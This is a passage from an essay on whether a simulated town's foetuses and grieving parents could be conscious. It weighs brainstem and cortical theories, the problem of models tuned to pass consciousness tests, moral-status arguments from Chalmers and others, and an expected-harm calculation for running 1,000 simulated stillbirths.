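The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker came to this view partly through children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex. In 2004 he spent a week at Disney World with five families of such children. In his account, quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he says he had also read more than 26,000 messages between parents and carers. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted to events around them, and Merker couldn't believe that they felt nothing.

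Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports that the philosopher Matthias Michel isn't convinced the children are conscious, because much of what people do is unconscious. People with *blindsight*, who have damage to the visual part of the cortex, respond to things they insist they can't see. The children might respond to toys in a similar way. Blindsight is a reason for caution, but guessing a light's position is very different from giggling with your family, and nobody can ask the children what they experience.

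Marshall Devor and Mark Baron propose that the cortex identifies what is happening and the brainstem produces the experience of it, according to ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026). Their evidence is that extensive damage to the cortex can badly impair sight and hearing but usually leaves pain unchanged or makes it worse, whereas damage to certain parts of the brainstem reliably causes a coma. They had already suggested in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022) that the cortex evolved to supply information to a much older system that generates consciousness.

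The evidence about pain is stronger than the evidence about the children, because many adults with cortical damage can say that something hurts. But those adults still have some cortex left, so their reports show only that pain doesn't need the damaged parts. The comas are also weak evidence, because the upper brainstem could be necessary for experience without producing it. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* says most researchers see the upper brainstem this way, though the evidence doesn't rule out the view that it produces experience. Michel has said he would be impressed by a patient who lost the sense of pain through cortical damage and regained it when researchers stimulated deeper parts of the brain.

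In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) apply the brainstem view to the foetus. They pick out two systems, one that keeps the brain awake and another, the periaqueductal grey, that they think makes being awake feel good or bad. Both are fairly well developed in the last three months of pregnancy, so they conclude that a foetus can probably suffer by then and that doctors should give it pain relief during operations.

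Which parts of a simulated foetus matter depends on which of the two views is right. The Tokyo foetus has a cortex but no brainstem, so on Merker's view it lacks the part that feels. Sal-Sarria and colleagues also describe the brainstem's signals as slow and continuous, with chemicals spreading between cells and mixing with signals from the rest of the body. A program that passed on only spikes would miss most of that.

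### Passing by construction

Suppose the programmers keep adjusting the simulated foetus until its response to a broken pattern of beeps matches the Tübingen responses in size and timing. It then passes the test at 35 weeks only because they adjusted it to pass, and a stored recording of the signal would pass too.

In people, a one-way marker is useful because it rarely appears without consciousness, and nobody designs human foetuses to pass tests. But a simulated foetus is designed, and if its programmers fitted the model to show the marker, the marker is no longer good evidence of consciousness. Using several markers doesn't help if the programmers fitted the model to all of them.

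A result is more informative if nobody aimed for it. For example, the programmers could fit the model only to recordings of foetuses at rest at 30 weeks, and then let it grow. If it began to respond to broken patterns some weeks later, mainly when its heart rate was variable, they would learn something about how it works. They could also add an anaesthetic as a molecule that binds to certain receptors, without writing any rule for its effect on the brain, and see whether the markers disappear. And they could check that the response depends on the wiring by scrambling it, as Muñoz Arias did with the fruit fly.

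The most convincing results would be ones that surprised the programmers. Frohlich expected the complexity of brain activity to rise as a foetus or infant matured, but his team found that it fell. If programmers who shared his expectation built a model and the complexity of its simulated brain activity also fell, they are unlikely to have built in that result by accident.

Results like these are evidence that the simulated brain is organised like a real one, so a functionalist should become more confident that the simulated foetus feels whatever a real foetus feels. But someone who thinks feeling needs a real metabolism would have expected the same results, because a good model of a brain should behave like a brain.

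The operators can also look for things that no scan would show. For instance, if the program leaves out the placenta's sedatives, the simulated foetus might be awake for hours every day and could then have a longer conscious life before birth than any real foetus.

### When the parents say that they feel

The psychologist Lorina Naci told Scientific American that "the gold standard proof is self-report". Infants can't report on themselves, but the simulated parents can. The mother says losing the baby hurts more than anything ever has, and she would be baffled if anyone doubted it.

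Her words would be good evidence if she were a biological woman. But functionalists and biological naturalists both expect an accurate simulation of a human brain to say this, so hearing it gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

The source of her words does matter. If the programmers recorded grieving people and had her repeat what they said, or trained her speech on human conversations, then other people's feelings explain her words. The same worry applies to language models, which Scientific American says can narrate an "experience".

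Suppose that the programmers supplied no language. The first inhabitants grunted and pointed, and over many generations their descendants invented words. They use one of these words both for a burnt hand and for the weeks after a death. Some of them wonder whether other people's pain is like their own, and one writes a book arguing that no description of the body could capture pain. They can't have got any of this from us. Something in their brains makes them think that they have an inner life, and the same sort of thing seems to make us think that we have one.

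If a whole simulated culture discovered the puzzle of consciousness, that would be the best evidence of sentience anyone could get from what the inhabitants say. Illusionists would regard the matter as settled. Biological naturalists would at least find it awkward, because they would have to say the culture did so without being conscious. They could answer that pain causes such talk in us, and that the computer only calculates what pain would cause.

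This answer is more plausible if the inhabitants' brains are copies of human ones. People who build a brain from human scans copy whatever makes humans talk about feelings, even if they supply no language. The inhabitants' talk about feelings would be stronger evidence of sentience if they had evolved inside the simulation from something like a worm, because then nobody would have copied the talk or the brain that produces it.

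### Who counts

If the inhabitants can feel, it presumably matters how the operators treat them. Chalmers discusses this in *Reality+*, using the idea of *moral status*. A being has moral status if people have to take its welfare into account for its own sake. Unlike a rock, a dog has moral status.

Chalmers thinks that moral status depends on consciousness. He argues for this with the *zombie trolley problem*. A runaway trolley is about to kill one conscious human. You can switch it to another track, where it will kill five zombies, who have no conscious experience. When Chalmers polled people, most said you should switch. If they're right, consciousness makes a big difference to how much somebody matters.

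It's harder to show that beings without consciousness don't matter at all. Chalmers also asks whether you should kill one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies. Some people choose to kill the chicken, and his own intuition wavers. His wavering matters because, if zombies had no moral status, even a planet of them shouldn't outweigh a chicken.

The rival view is that a being can matter morally because it has goals or relationships, whether or not it feels anything. The simulated parents painted a room and chose a name, and the stillbirth ruined their plans. On this view, something bad happened to them even if they felt no grief. The foetus had no plans, so the view gives less reason for moral concern about the infants than about the parents.

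Peter Singer thinks that only beings who can suffer or enjoy things have interests that count. Chalmers objects that it would be monstrous to kill a "Vulcan", an imagined being who sees and thinks consciously but never feels pleasure or pain, to save an hour on the way to work. Chalmers seems right, but the disagreement matters little for newborns. In Chalmers's survey with Passos-Ferreira, 87 per cent of people thought that newborns have experiences with an emotional side.

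Chalmers believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, so he concludes that it's wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He recognizes that this may sound wrong, and asks the reader to imagine being one of the five. But if he's mistaken about consciousness, anyone who follows his advice lets a person die to protect computer processes.

### Three different harms

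The stillbirths could be bad in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

A simulated foetus might have felt pain before it died. This would require that simulated brains can feel, that foetuses of that age can feel, and that this one was awake enough to feel. Koch would deny that even a real foetus is awake enough. Any pain would probably have lasted for hours or days.

An infant who never felt anything can't have suffered, but it may have lost the life it was going to have. Chalmers denies moral status only to things that have no capacity for consciousness "and never will have". A healthy foetus that isn't conscious yet will be one day, so it might already have moral status. It's less clear whether a foetus does if a rule in the program meant it was always going to die. Some philosophers think that death harms whoever would otherwise have had a good future. Others think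 that death can't be a loss to something that was never conscious.

The parents' grief is the most straightforward harm, because the only doubt about adults is whether simulated beings can be sentient. Each infant has two parents, and their grief can last for years, so if anyone in the simulation suffers, the parents probably do most of the suffering.

### How careful to be

In a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, and a simulated foetus would get whatever pain relief a real one should get.

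Sandberg also pointed out that emulations allow perfect painkillers, because researchers can block the output of the pain system directly. He warned that this works only if they know where suffering comes from. Researchers don't yet know this for a simulated foetus. If they block the signals from the thalamus to the cortex, the foetus feels no pain on the cortical view, but on Devor and Baron's view it might still be in severe pain.

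Others have suggested stricter or more flexible rules. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch argues for precautions proportionate to the risk wherever sentience is a realistic possibility.

Caution should be proportionate because it can also do harm. A simulation of gestation might help doctors prevent real stillbirths, which certainly cause parents grief. Money spent on protecting the simulated infants also isn't available for infants who are known to need it.

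It's also much easier to be careful before the simulation starts, because once it's running, the cautious choice isn't always obvious. Switching it off would end the lives of everyone in the town if the inhabitants are sentient. The operators could edit the parents' brains so that they don't grieve, but if the parents are people, that means altering their minds without asking them.

### A thousand simulated stillbirths

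Suppose researchers want to run a simulation with 1,000 stillbirths to find out what causes real ones. The numbers are invented, and the unit is one day of severe suffering.

Suppose that, if simulated people can feel, each stillborn foetus has a 30 per cent chance of a day in pain and each of its two parents has 200 days of severe grief. One stillbirth then causes an average of 0.3 + 200 + 200 = 400.3 days of suffering, and 1,000 stillbirths cause 400,300. If there is a 10 per cent chance that simulated people can feel, the expected harm of running a simulation with 1,000 stillbirths is 40,030 days of suffering.

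Now suppose the research has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and preventing 500 real stillbirths, which is 50 on average. Each real stillbirth also means a loss of 400.3 days, so the expected harm of not running the simulation is 50 × 400.3 = 20,015 days.

| Chance that simulated people can feel | Expected harm of running it | Expected harm of not running it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200,150 days | 20,015 days |
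| 10% | 40,030 days | 20,015 days |
| 5% | 20,015 days | 20,015 days |
| 1% | 4,003 days | 20,015 days |

The break-even point is 5 per cent, so the researchers shouldn't run the simulation if the newborn has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, but they should if the chance is 1 per cent. Nobody has a good argument for choosing one of these figures over the other. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 39 per cent of people thought that some future AI systems will be conscious, but they weren't asked about simulated infants, and the share of people who believe something isn't the probability that it's true. The decision also depends on the other estimates. If the research has only a 2 per cent chance of success, the break-even point drops to 1 per cent.

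Some of the hardest questions do not affect the break-even point. If each infant also loses 25,000 good days of life, and a lost good day counts as much as a day of suffering, both columns get about 63 times bigger. The break-even point stays at 5 per cent because real infants lose those days too.

An average also doesn't show how the risk is spread. A 10 per cent chance that the 1,000 couples grieve gives an average of 100 grieving couples, but the actual number would be either all 1,000 or, more likely, none. Someone who especially wants to avoid creating suffering on a large scale might refuse to run the simulation even if the chance were 1 per cent.

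The calculation is more useful for comparing precautions. A perfect painkiller for the foetuses would remove only 30 of the 40,030 days, while replacing the parents with simple scripts that feel nothing would remove the other 40,000. Researchers studying placentas and lungs don't need grieving parents, so they would lose almost nothing by doing this. They could also leave out most of the foetus's cortex, since anencephalic infants can breathe without one. But if they want to know why a newborn doesn't start breathing, they have to simulate the brainstem in detail, and Merker, Devor and Baron think the brainstem is what produces feeling.
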